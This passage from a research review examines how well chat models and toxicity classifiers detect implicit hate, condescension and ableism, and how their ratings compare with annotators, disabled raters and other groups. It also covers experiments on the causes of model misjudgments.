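A model's confidence can help a moderator decide which answers to check if correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which good average calibration of this sort doesn't ensure. Zhang and colleagues measured how well confidence separates the two as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. GPT-3.5 scored lowest on *Latent Hatred*, the dataset where it made the most errors, with 58% for stated confidence and 67% for word probabilities. On ToxiGen it scored 79% and 96%.

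Ni and colleagues gave models the original annotation guidelines and asked what proportion of annotators would give a text the label in question. In 92.5% of 120 comparisons, the models' estimates were closer to the real votes than the results of ten repeated runs were, although repeated runs were better at predicting the majority label. Lu and colleagues' method therefore probably underestimates how well the models could have predicted disagreement.

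Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, provide the most recent results. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to divide 100% between "yes", "no" and "unclear" for comments from a hate speech dataset. They then measured the distance between these percentages and the annotators' votes, where 0 means identical:

| | Percentages | Most likely answer only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.268 | 0.293 |
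| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The percentages were closer to the votes for every model, but the improvement was small for GPT-5.6 Luna. Hedging alone would produce some improvement, since any answer short of certainty is closer to a split vote. A better test is whether models hedge more on the comments that annotators disagree about, and those results were mixed. Annotators agreed most on the comments each model was most certain about, but there was no consistent pattern at middling levels of certainty. The dataset covers hate speech of all kinds, so the results may not hold for implied hostility.

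### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 (2025) write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Ni and colleagues suspected that this training might make a model worse at predicting disagreement among annotators, because every practice problem has one right answer.

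The study compared DeepSeek's reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The tasks covered hate speech from the social network Gab, emotions in Reddit comments, and preferences between chatbot replies. Each task included a set of contested texts, on which at least two annotators, and at least a third of the total, disagreed with the majority. On these texts, the reasoning models predicted the split in annotators' votes better than the chat models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely made a significant difference. But asking the chat models to reason step by step before answering improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

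Ni and colleagues read examples on which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. This fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to look for one, but doesn't prove it, because the four smaller reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning.

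The evidence is also weaker for hate speech than for the other tasks. On the contested Gab posts, with no examples in the prompt, the reasoning models' predictions were off by 22 percentage points on average. The ordinary models were off by 21 points when they reasoned step by step and by 23 when they didn't. On a random sample of Gab posts, the reasoning models were off by 18 points, compared with 20 for the ordinary models with step-by-step reasoning and 23 without it.

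None of these predictions was good. On the contested posts, the minority share lies between a third and a half, so a program that always predicted 50% would be off by at most 17 points. The best chat model in any setting was off by 17 points on average. That program couldn't identify contested posts, however, and the chat models had some success at this on the random sample, where the best of them reached a correlation of 0.46 between predicted and actual disagreement. DeBERTa, a small encoder trained on thousands of Gab posts with their vote shares, reached 0.55.

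In Lu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o. Wang and Li turned reasoning off, so their results don't show whether the models of 2026 have the weakness that Ni and colleagues describe.

### Training on contested examples

*Agreeing to Disagree* found that tweets annotators disagreed about still helped classifiers learn, even though developers might leave them out of the training data because their labels are unreliable. Lu and colleagues found the same for chat models when they fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on 1,800 tweets from each level of agreement. The table shows the model's accuracy on all test tweets, and its accuracy and squared error on those that split annotators three to two.

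| Training tweets | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, three to two | Error, three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 54.1 | 0.229 |
| Unanimous | 75.8 | 58.2 | 0.237 |
| Four to one | 77.0 | 59.7 | 0.229 |
| Three to two | 74.0 | 56.3 | 0.167 |
| All three levels | 84.2 | 64.4 | 0.215 |

When trained on all three levels, this small model did about as well as GPT-4o, which reached 83.9% with the best set of examples in its prompt. The small model did better than when trained on a single level, probably partly because the mixed set had three times as many tweets. The 64.4% on three-to-two tweets is close to the 68% that a second panel of annotators might reach.

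Training only on three-to-two tweets gave the lowest error but lowered accuracy, probably because the labels of such tweets are nearly arbitrary, so the model couldn't learn a firm rule from them and its answers varied more. By contrast, including examples in GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy but also slightly raised its error on three-to-two tweets, from 0.192 to between 0.198 and 0.211.

The improvement hardly carried over to implicit hate speech. Lu and colleagues also used *Latent Hatred* to test the versions trained on a single level of annotator agreement. The best gain there was from 58.9% to 59.4% accuracy, compared with six points on MD-Agreement. Other fine-tuned detectors had similar trouble with unfamiliar data.

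In a follow-up, *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B to give each tweet a label, an explanation that mentions why people might disagree, and a confidence score that reflects how the annotators' votes split. The first stage of training gave tweets with high agreement more weight in learning the label and tweets with low agreement more weight in learning the explanation. The second stage used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations and confidence scores close to the actual split.

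On MD-Agreement, the average gap between Qwen's predicted vote share and the annotators' actual vote share fell from 27 percentage points before training to 16 afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on majority labels reduced it only to 20, and predicting the same share for every tweet would have given a gap of about 29 at best. Accuracy also rose, from 67.5% to 83.6%, slightly more than with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the method needs several votes for every training text, and many toxicity datasets publish only the majority label.

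## Comparisons with ratings by disabled people and other groups

Majority labels and vote shares both give every annotator the same weight. That is doubtful for remarks that mainly hurt the people they are addressed to, because those people are usually a minority of the annotators. The World Health Organization estimates that about 16% of people have a significant disability. If a researcher picks three annotators at random from such a population, the chance that most of them are disabled is about 7%, and with five annotators it is about 3%. So when disabled and non-disabled people judge a comment differently, the majority label nearly always matches the non-disabled view, and a model whose ratings match those of disabled people scores lower.

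Several studies have compared chat models' ratings with those of disabled people. GPT-4 Turbo (2023) rated ableist comments, which express prejudice against disabled people, as somewhat less toxic than disabled people did, but its average rating was closer to theirs than non-disabled people's was. GPT-4o (2024) rated such comments as more toxic than disabled Americans did. Disabled people also disagree with one another, especially about praise and pity, so their ratings don't give a single correct answer.

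### Two hundred comments

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) searched Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people called out ableist remarks, and took further examples from published accounts. They collected 175 comments that were ableist and 25 that were not. They classed 113 of the ableist comments as implicit, such as patronizing praise and invasive questions, and 62 as explicit, such as slurs and threats.

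The researchers then recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people in the United States, who each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and for ableism on a scale from 1 to 10. Four chat models from 2023 and 2024 rated all the comments 20 times, and the researchers averaged these ratings. They also ran three toxicity classifiers, Perspective API, OpenAI's Moderation API and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, and used the highest score each gave a comment in any category.

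| | Toxicity, ableist comments | Toxicity, other comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled raters | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
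| OpenAI Moderation | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| Azure | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |

The paper's text gives the classifiers an average of 2.46 on ableist comments, which its own table contradicts.

The biggest gaps between chat models and disabled raters were on comments without aggressive wording. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity of 9.67, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The comment is phrased as a compliment, but the speaker tells an autistic person how to feel about their condition and credits the diagnosis with their intelligence. "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see," which implies that blind people usually dress badly, got 8.40 from disabled raters and 2.60 from Gemini.

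Phutane and colleagues picked these examples because the gaps were large. A model's rating differed from the disabled raters' average by more than two standard deviations on 20 of the 175 ableist comments. On average, at most six or seven disabled people rated each comment, so a score like 9.67 comes from a handful of people.

### How far GPT-4 fell short

GPT-4's average rating for ableist comments was 0.8 points below that of disabled raters, while non-disabled raters' average was 1.1 points below. Claude and Llama were closer to the disabled raters than GPT-4 was, and only Gemini was further from them than non-disabled raters were. A company that replaced non-disabled crowdworkers with GPT-4 would therefore have moved its average rating slightly closer to that of disabled raters.

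The classifiers' averages are harder to interpret because their scores don't measure the same thing as people's ratings. Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to call a comment toxic, while a person rates how bad the comment is. A fairer test is the gap between scores for the ableist comments and the 25 others. The gap was 4.5 points for disabled raters, 3.6 for non-disabled raters and 3.3 for GPT-4, but only 1.4 to 2.1 for the classifiers. However, the other comments were easy to tell apart from the ableist ones. For example, "Reddit is so toxic sometimes!" has nothing to do with disability.

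GPT-4 looks worse on rank correlation, which measures how closely a model's ordering of comments by toxicity matches people's, whatever its average score. GPT-4's correlation with disabled raters was 0.36, the lowest of the four chat models and no better than Perspective's. Gemini had the highest correlation of the chat models at 0.51, despite its low average, while Azure and OpenAI Moderation reached 0.56 and 0.57. If a tool scores everything too low but in roughly the right order, a moderator can lower the threshold for flagging. That wouldn't help much with GPT-4, because its ordering differed too much from the raters'.

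However, the comparison may favour the classifiers. The chat models' correlations cover only the ableist comments, and Phutane and colleagues don't say whether the classifiers' correlations do too. If they also include the 25 easy comments, that alone would make them higher. Each comment also had few raters, which adds noise to the human averages and lowers every correlation.

The paper concludes that chat models match disabled people on explicit comments but struggle with implicit ones. For GPT-4, the evidence for this is thin. Its shortfall on implicit comments had an effect size $r$ of 0.13, where 0.1 usually counts as small and 0.5 as large. The test statistic was $Z = -1.79$, which passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-tailed test, in which the researcher looks for a difference in one direction. A two-tailed test requires 1.96. The effect size follows from the formula

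$$r = \frac{|Z|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the published value fits $n = 200$, the number of all comments. With the 113 implicit ones, $r$ would be 0.17, which is still small. Across all the ableist comments, GPT-4's shortfall was clearer ($Z = -3.88$), which is hard to reconcile with a weak result on implicit comments and no significant one on explicit comments. Gemini's shortfall on implicit comments was much larger than GPT-4's, with a published effect size of 0.47, and the classifiers' were between 0.76 and 0.97.

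### Ableist but not toxic

The result also depends on the question asked. When asked how ableist the same comments were, GPT-4 gave an average rating of 7.73, higher than the disabled raters' 7.15. It apparently recognized the prejudice in many comments that it rated as only moderately toxic. Disabled raters hardly distinguished toxicity from ableism, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.83.

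Some of this difference may come from the instructions. The survey defined a toxic comment as one that creates "a hostile or negative environment", but the models got no definition. A model that interprets "toxic" as openly abusive will give patronizing praise a low score even if it can recognize that the praise is patronizing. Platforms trying to detect ableism should therefore ask the model about ableism specifically, not just toxicity.

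Claude and Llama also rated the harmless comments as significantly more ableist than disabled people did. One of these comments explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them. Disabled raters gave it 1.33 for ableism, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama gave it 6.0. A moderation system that relied on such ratings could remove disabled people's own advocacy.

### What disabled people thought of the explanations

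Another 40 disabled people reviewed the reasons the chat models gave for their ableism ratings. They said the models could name common forms of ableism, but found many explanations too general. GPT-4 wrote that a remark about dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, "reinforces stereotypes about their abilities", which one participant called "really generic". Another comment was that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude called this a misunderstanding of disability but didn't mention that many blind people have some sight.

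Participants also objected that Llama often labeled comments "not ableist, but potentially condescending". They considered condescension toward disabled people ableist, regardless of the speaker's intent. They also found some explanations too harsh. For example, Gemini labeled a prayer for someone's wheelchair to disappear "extremely malicious", but a disabled participant suggested that people who say such things may not realize that some injuries are permanent. Many wanted warmer explanations, with real-life examples, that would teach the speaker something.

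The participants evidently knew that the explanations came from AI, which may have affected their opinions. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) avoided this problem by telling participants that all the annotations were AI-generated, although half were based on the work of disabled people.

The researchers first had GPT-4o write seven short stories about disabled characters. In one, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" when her coffee is ready, which a third of the later participants considered ableist. A group of 110 disabled people marked the ableist phrases, explained them and suggested corrections. The researchers combined these responses into one set of annotations per story, keeping any phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason. GPT-4o produced a second set on its own. Just over 100 other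 disabled people then compared the two sets.

Participants agreed with GPT-4o's annotations and the human annotations equally often, 72.3% of the time. When asked which they preferred overall, 43.9% chose GPT-4o's, 23.4% chose the human ones, and the rest had no preference. They liked GPT-4o's clear and consistent style. The human annotations were more moving and showed more knowledge of disability culture, but they were wordy, and their corrections didn't always match their explanations. Some participants complained that GPT-4o edited too much, for example by removing a character's deafness.

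This is a better result for a chat model than the one in Phutane and colleagues' study, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o detects ableism as well as disabled people do:

- GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of the combined human explanations and corrections, which the researchers then edited, so the human set was partly its work too. The inconsistencies that participants disliked may also have come from merging many people's answers.
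- Participants judged only the phrases that an annotator had marked. The 72.3% is therefore closer to precision than to recall, and ableism that GPT-4o missed didn't count against it.
- Reading an explanation can change people's minds. One autistic participant saw no ableism in a story until the notes pointed it out, so agreeing with an annotation is weaker evidence than marking the same phrase independently.

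### Newer models and raters in India

Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, reused 100 of the comments, 85 of them ableist, with newer models. They collected ratings from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, and tested four American and four Indian chat models. This time the scale ran from 0 to 10. To compare the two studies, one can convert each average toxicity rating into a position on its scale, where 0% is the lowest possible rating and 100% the highest:

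| Ableist comments | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters in the US | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini Flash, then Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 in both | 66% | 71% |

The human ratings stayed the same, but every chat model's ratings moved from below them to above them. Both studies used Llama 3.1, so its rise of five points is a rough estimate of the effect of the new prompt and selection of comments. The other models rose by 11 to 35 points, so most of their change probably came from the models themselves. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated ableism even higher, at 8.98 and 9.32, compared with 6.47 for disabled Americans. GPT-4o gave the 15 other comments lower scores than people did, so it wasn't simply rating everything higher. By 2025, then, the common claim that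 chat models underrate harm to disabled people no longer held for these models. Searches of research from 2025 and 2026 found no such comparison for GPT-5 or later models.

Indian raters found the ableist comments slightly more toxic on average than American raters did, but the two groups disagreed about which comments were toxic. "It's amazing how positive you are!" got an ableism rating of 5.28 from Americans and 1.63 from Indians, many of whom took it as encouragement. "Are you sure your partner loves you?" got 0.67 from Americans, who thought it would be rude to say to anyone, and 8.13 from Indians, who saw a suggestion that the partner stays out of pity. The correlation between the two groups' toxicity ratings was 0.51, no higher than Gemini's correlation with disabled Americans in the first study. A chat model could therefore predict American ratings about as well as disabled people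 in another country could.

The American models' ratings of praise were closer to those of American raters than to those of Indian raters. Indian raters gave the comment "I attended a charity for your disability once, it was very motivating" 2.8 for ableism, while American raters gave it 5.78 and the American models gave it 6.18. GPT-4o labelled it "inspiration porn", the activist Stella Young's term for treating disabled people as inspiring just because they are disabled. Telling the models that the reader was in India made no significant difference for most of the models.

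Phutane and Vashistha conclude that Western models consistently rate harm higher than disabled Indians do. This is true of the models' ableism ratings, but for toxicity Claude and Llama were within 0.1 points of the Indian average. Three of the four Indian models rated toxicity well below that average. These models were fairly small and their explanations were often plainly wrong, so their low ratings probably reflect weak comprehension more than an Indian point of view.

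The American models were also more lenient in Hindi, while Indian raters' scores hardly changed with the language. GPT-4o rated the compliment on a blind person's fashion sense 7.67 for ableism in English and 2.67 in formal Hindi. Translation may explain some of the other drops. The toxicity score for "What is wrong with you?" fell from 8.32 to 3.17, but the Hindi version is closer to "What is your trouble?"

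### A small detector for ableism

A small model can learn to detect a harm once someone has defined it precisely. For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six language models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about job candidates. They defined eight kinds of subtle harm, such as treating a disabled adult like a child or crediting someone with extraordinary talent because of a disability. Four experts with personal experience of disability helped refine the definitions, and the researchers labelled 165 conversations by hand.

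GPT-5-chat (2025) did best of the five chat models tested, with macro-F1 scores of 75 to 97 out of 100. It scored 90 on extraordinary talent, the pattern in the "gift" comment that GPT-4 had rated low. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) scored between 70 and 91. More reasoning often made GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini worse. Perspective, Azure, OpenAI Moderation and a fourth tool, Detoxify, flagged nothing.

The researchers then had GPT-5-chat label the remaining 2,655 conversations and fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on those labels. On 100 test conversations, the small model's eight scores averaged 89, compared with 84 for GPT-5-chat. But a model trained on GPT-5-chat's labels is unlikely to surpass it, and both averaged 81 on a separate set of 60 conversations, so the small model probably matched GPT-5-chat at a much lower cost.

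These scores can't be compared with GPT-4's 54 on *Don't Patronize Me!* because the prompts contained the definitions, some also included labelled examples, and conversations written by language models tend to repeat the same phrases. The researchers supplied the answer key, so the test doesn't show how a panel of disabled people would have judged the conversations.

### Race, gender and other groups

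With larger datasets, researchers can test whether chat models agree more with some groups of annotators than with others. Earlier results conflicted, with one study finding that models agreed most with white annotators and women and another that they agreed most with Asian Americans. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets with 219,359 annotations of offensive or hateful language.

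In all five datasets, both models' ratings agreed more with those of white annotators than with those of Black annotators. No other difference held in all five. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations were 0.67 with white annotators and 0.42 with Black annotators in one dataset, but 0.47 and 0.42 in another. Some of this gap may be a statistical effect, because there were far more white annotators and averages of many ratings are easier to predict. Differences between men and women changed direction from one dataset to the next.

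The researchers then estimated the chance that a model's label matched an individual annotator's. The annotator's gender and ethnicity and the dataset predicted this very poorly, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a measure of fit from 0 to 1) of 0.015. Adding the text's label and difficulty, the annotator's sensitivity to offence and their agreement with others in their group raised it to 0.213. After these adjustments, the odds of a match were still about 11% lower for a Black annotator than for a white one. If a white annotator matched the model 60% of the time, a comparable Black annotator would match it about 57% of the time. Increasing the text's difficulty by two standard deviations would reduce the 60% to about 21%.

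However, the effect of difficulty results partly from how Alipour and colleagues measured it. They treated a text as more difficult the more annotators disagreed about it, and no single label can match annotators who gave different ones. The study also didn't account for whom each text was about, so it can show whether a model agrees with Black annotators in general, but not about remarks aimed at Black people.

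How outsiders' ratings differ from those of the targeted group seems to depend on the group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared the two sets of ratings. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members did to content about Asian people, as non-disabled people did with ableist comments. But they gave higher ratings than members did to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Using the targeted group's labels would therefore make a detector stricter for some groups and more lenient for others.

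Models also apply different thresholds for hate to different groups. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), the targeted group significantly shifted the model's threshold in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Most models, for example, had a lower threshold for comments about Jewish people. In *StereoTales* (2026), models' ratings of the harm of various stereotypes correlated at 0.64 with those of 247 people in Britain. The models most underestimated the harm of stereotypes about education, employment and income, topics close to those of much condescending writing about the poor. The British raters were a general panel, so people who had been poor or unemployed might have agreed with the models more or less than the panel did.

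### Whose judgment should count

Relying on the judgment of the people a text addresses is most justified when the question is how the text affects them. A charity that wants to know whether an appeal will humiliate disabled readers should ask disabled readers, and the opinion of a non-disabled majority is irrelevant. Disabled readers may also notice an implication that others miss.

It is much less clear what to do when disabled raters disagree with each other. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four annotators with personal experience of disability judged 525 chatbot responses, with two annotators for each response. Their average kappa was 0.31, but for pity and glorification it was 0.09, barely above chance. In that category, which is the closest to condescension, the label depended mostly on which two annotators read the response. A fifth rater, who had no lived experience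 of disability, settled the disputes and called 57 of the 143 disputed responses harmful. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) similarly argues that studies that divide raters into group members and outsiders hide differences of opinion among the members.

Researchers don't always defer to affected people even when they intend to. Phutane and Vashistha use Indian raters' scores as the ground truth for judging the models, but they also describe these raters as "overlooking the infantilizing or dismissive tone" of some compliments. That description makes sense only if the ratings don't define the harm. If disabled people can miss condescension toward themselves, as anyone can, their ratings are good evidence of it but don't settle whether a remark is condescending.

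Much of the difficulty comes from asking whether a comment is toxic without saying to whom. "What share of disabled Americans would find this hurtful?" has a definite answer, which may differ for disabled people in India, and researchers can score a model on it even if opinion is evenly split. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) takes this approach with gender. It asks models and people to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compares their estimates with ratings from those groups. A platform would still have to decide how many hurt readers justify removing a comment.

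## Experiments on why models misjudge subtle text

Some of a chat model's apparent errors disappear when the prompt specifies whose reaction to consider. Others remain, such as GPT-4's failure to flag a plain stereotype about single-parent families. Researchers have offered five explanations. A model may fail to infer what a text implies, or it may react to the wording instead of the meaning. It may apply its own idea of toxicity rather than the definition in the prompt. It may lack context, or its answer may depend on the form of the question. The supporting experiments used hateful, offensive or generally toxic text rather than condescending text, and most of the models date from 2023 to 2025.

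One condescending sentence can illustrate all five. Suppose a charity writes, "Thanks to our donors, even these families can dream of a better future." The writer plainly means well, but "even" implies that nobody would expect such families to have dreams, and "thanks to our donors" presents those dreams as a gift.

### Working out what a text implies

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, compared the implications that human annotators and GPT-4o (2024) found in Reddit comments. The comments come from threads about events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. One commenter asks why Ukrainians think it's okay to join a protest in a country that isn't theirs. The annotators took this to imply that Ukrainian refugees in Poland were behaving badly.

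Three annotators filled in a form about each comment, recording whom the implication was about, whether it concerned the target's situation, character or behaviour, and whether it was negative. Software turned the answers into a short standard sentence. GPT-4o filled in a similar form without seeing any examples.

The researchers then checked 47 English comments in which all the annotators had found a toxic implication. GPT-4o's sentence was identical to at least one annotator's in 10 cases and differed only slightly in another 13. It matched none of the annotators' sentences in 10 cases, and in the remaining 14 it reported no implication.

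Some of these 24 failures may reflect trouble with the form rather than with understanding. GPT-4o also described each implication in its own words, and Schouten and colleagues found that these descriptions often matched an annotator's when the form didn't. The 14 blanks are ambiguous too, because the instructions asked GPT-4o to fill in the form only for comments it considered toxic. It could have left a form blank because it missed the implication, or because it recognised the implication and judged it acceptable.

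The annotators didn't always agree with one another either. Depending on the question, all three gave the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected their mistakes and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% for every question about the implication's content.

The study probably overstates GPT-4o's performance, because the researchers used GPT-4o to choose the threads and kept only the 10% or so that it classified as toxic. The annotators therefore never saw threads in which it had missed every implication.

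ToxiREX documents the problem but doesn't isolate its cause, because the researchers didn't vary anything. A direct test would give the model the implied claim and check whether its verdict changed. Jaremko and colleagues came closest to this when they raised GPT-4's score by splitting one question into three. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* that GPT-4o often misinterprets hate expressed through metaphor.

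A researcher could ask a model what "even" suggests about the families in the charity's sentence. If the model answered correctly but still labelled the sentence harmless, its error would not come from missing what the word implies.

### Reacting to the wording

In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded sentences from HateCheck while trying to keep their meaning. HateCheck is a collection of short sentences that each test one ability of a hate speech detector. The researchers grouped the sentences by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity. For example, "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" is hateful but contains no profanity, while "The fucking train is late again" is profane but harmless.

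They tested four open chat models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and made three kinds of change. They hid the profane word behind a blank marker, replaced it with a label that said only that a profanity had stood there, or added a swear word to the end of a clean sentence. The paper presents the results mainly as charts, which show this pattern:

| Change | Accuracy on hateful sentences | Accuracy on harmless sentences |
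|---|---|---|
| Hide the profanity | Falls in every model | Rises sharply, often to nearly 100% |
| Label it as profanity | Falls much less, sometimes rises | Better in larger models than in smaller ones |
| Add profanity | Hardly changes | Falls sharply |

The best evidence comes from harmless sentences that contain swear words. A complaint about a late train is harmless with or without the swear word, so if hiding that word changes the model's verdict, the model was reacting to it. The experiment shows that profanity causes the model to flag harmless text.

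The drop on hateful sentences is harder to interpret because that group apparently includes sentences with slurs, and hiding a slur may remove the hate. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences probably stopped being hateful. Adding profanity can also change a sentence's meaning. HateCheck's harmless sentences include neutral statements about groups, and a statement like "Many Muslims live here" sounds hostile if the speaker adds "Fuck."

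Training a model for moderation seems to reduce the problem. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model that Meta built from Llama 3.1, was more robust than the chat models to hiding and adding profanity. It also did best on the unaltered harmless sentences with profanity. One of the chat models was Llama 3.1 at the same size, so the difference between those two must come from the extra training.

The experiment gives less evidence about why models miss hateful text. Adding profanity to clean hateful sentences made almost no difference, though it should have helped if the models had overlooked them for lack of it. Either the models already recognised most of these sentences or something else hid the hate. Friendly words may hide contempt in a way that the absence of swearing does not, but Ye and colleagues did not test them. The evidence for that remains indirect, such as GPT-4's low toxicity rating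 for the remark that autism is a "gift".

The words "thanks", "dream" and "better future" make the charity's sentence warm. A colder version, "Our donors paid, so even these families can expect something now," implies the same thing about the families. If a model flagged the colder version but not the original, the warm wording would explain the difference.

### The model's own idea of toxicity

A prompt can define toxicity, but the model has already learned an idea of it in training. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how far a prompt can change that idea. Nine models from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama, labelled 1,000 texts from each of five toxicity datasets.

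They first asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how similar its explanation was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so similarity to the definition accounts for about a sixth (0.41²) of the variance in accuracy between models on the same dataset. Models that were better at reciting the test texts from memory did not tend to be more accurate.

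The researchers then looked at texts that a model had labelled wrongly when the prompt only named the category. Adding definitions or examples, or using automatically improved prompts, corrected 34.8% of these errors. Errors that the model had made with more than 90% confidence were corrected least often, at only 20.8%. In a separate test, the researchers added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, which together corrected only 18.7% of the errors.

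New instructions also introduce errors. On average, adding a dataset's own definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since changing a yes-or-no label either corrects an error or introduces one, these figures imply that the definition corrected about 65 errors and introduced about 48 for every 1,000 texts.

These results fit the idea that a model keeps applying its own standard, but wrong labels in the datasets would produce the same pattern. If annotators mislabelled a text, a good model should give a different label with high confidence and keep giving it. Experts found many such mistakes in the THOS labels. Casanova and colleagues repeated their analysis on a dataset designed to reduce one kind of labelling bias, and prompting still corrected fewer than half of the errors. That bias is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't rule out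 ordinary labelling mistakes.

In their clearest experiment, Casanova and colleagues deliberately gave models the wrong definition. With a narrow definition of hate speech borrowed from another dataset, the models flagged too few texts, by up to 12 percentage points. With a broad definition of toxicity in online games, they flagged too many, by 13 points. A model's own idea of toxicity therefore limits the effect of a definition but doesn't completely override it. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so it didn't indicate when the definition was wrong. Casanova and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they couldn't change a model's idea of toxicity while keeping everything else about the model the same.

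Xiong (2026), in *Which definition of hate speech*, gives an example of a faulty idea built into models. Without being given a definition, Llama 3.1 (2024) and Gemma 4 (2026) recognised most hateful text and identified its targets well. But when Xiong asked about separate criteria for hate speech, the models misapplied the dominance criterion and labelled almost all hostile speech as dominating.

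Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found similar resistance with slurs that the targeted community has reclaimed. They gave GPT-4o, three smaller chat models and four moderation systems 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. Members of the relevant communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. None of the systems reliably matched these judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their decisions, so a model can repeat a definition in its explanation without having applied it.

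A model that applies "toxic" only to open abuse will label the charity's sentence non-toxic even if it detects the implication. An experiment could test this by replacing the word with the definition of condescension from *Don't Patronize Me!*. Wang and colleagues' prompt already included a definition but left out the annotators' unwritten decisions, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 scored poorly because it didn't follow the definition or because the prompt was incomplete.

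### Errors that persist under seven definitions

If definitions explained most errors, changing the definition should correct most of them. Dragomir (2026) tested this in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, using an extended version of HateCheck with 3,728 sentences. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, judged each sentence under seven definitions. Some of these followed Meta's and Reddit's policies, and one followed Croatian criminal law.

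Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% throughout, while Qwen's ranged from 81% to 89%. Llama got 355 sentences wrong under all seven definitions, and Qwen got 228 wrong. Most of them were harmless. The six largest groups among Llama's persistent errors were all harmless and account for 316 of the 355:

| Type of harmless sentence | Wrong under all seven definitions |
|---|---|
| Quotes hate speech to condemn it | 105 |
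| Mentions hate speech to condemn it | 90 |
| Negates a hateful claim | 34 |
| Attacks an individual | 34 |
| Attacks a group that hate speech rules don't protect | 28 |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | 25 |

Under every definition, Llama misjudged at least 27% of the 1,165 harmless sentences and at most 1.5% of the 2,563 hateful ones. HateCheck's harmless sentences are written to resemble hate speech, so the error rate on ordinary posts would be much lower.

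The models persistently misclassified as hateful sentences such as "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful." The speaker's disapproval is explicit, and several of the definitions say that condemning or reporting hate doesn't count as hate. Llama's accuracy on sentences of this kind ranged from 3% under the simplest definition to 34% under the one based on Reddit's policy. Qwen's best was 47%, under a restrictive definition that also made it miss more real hate.

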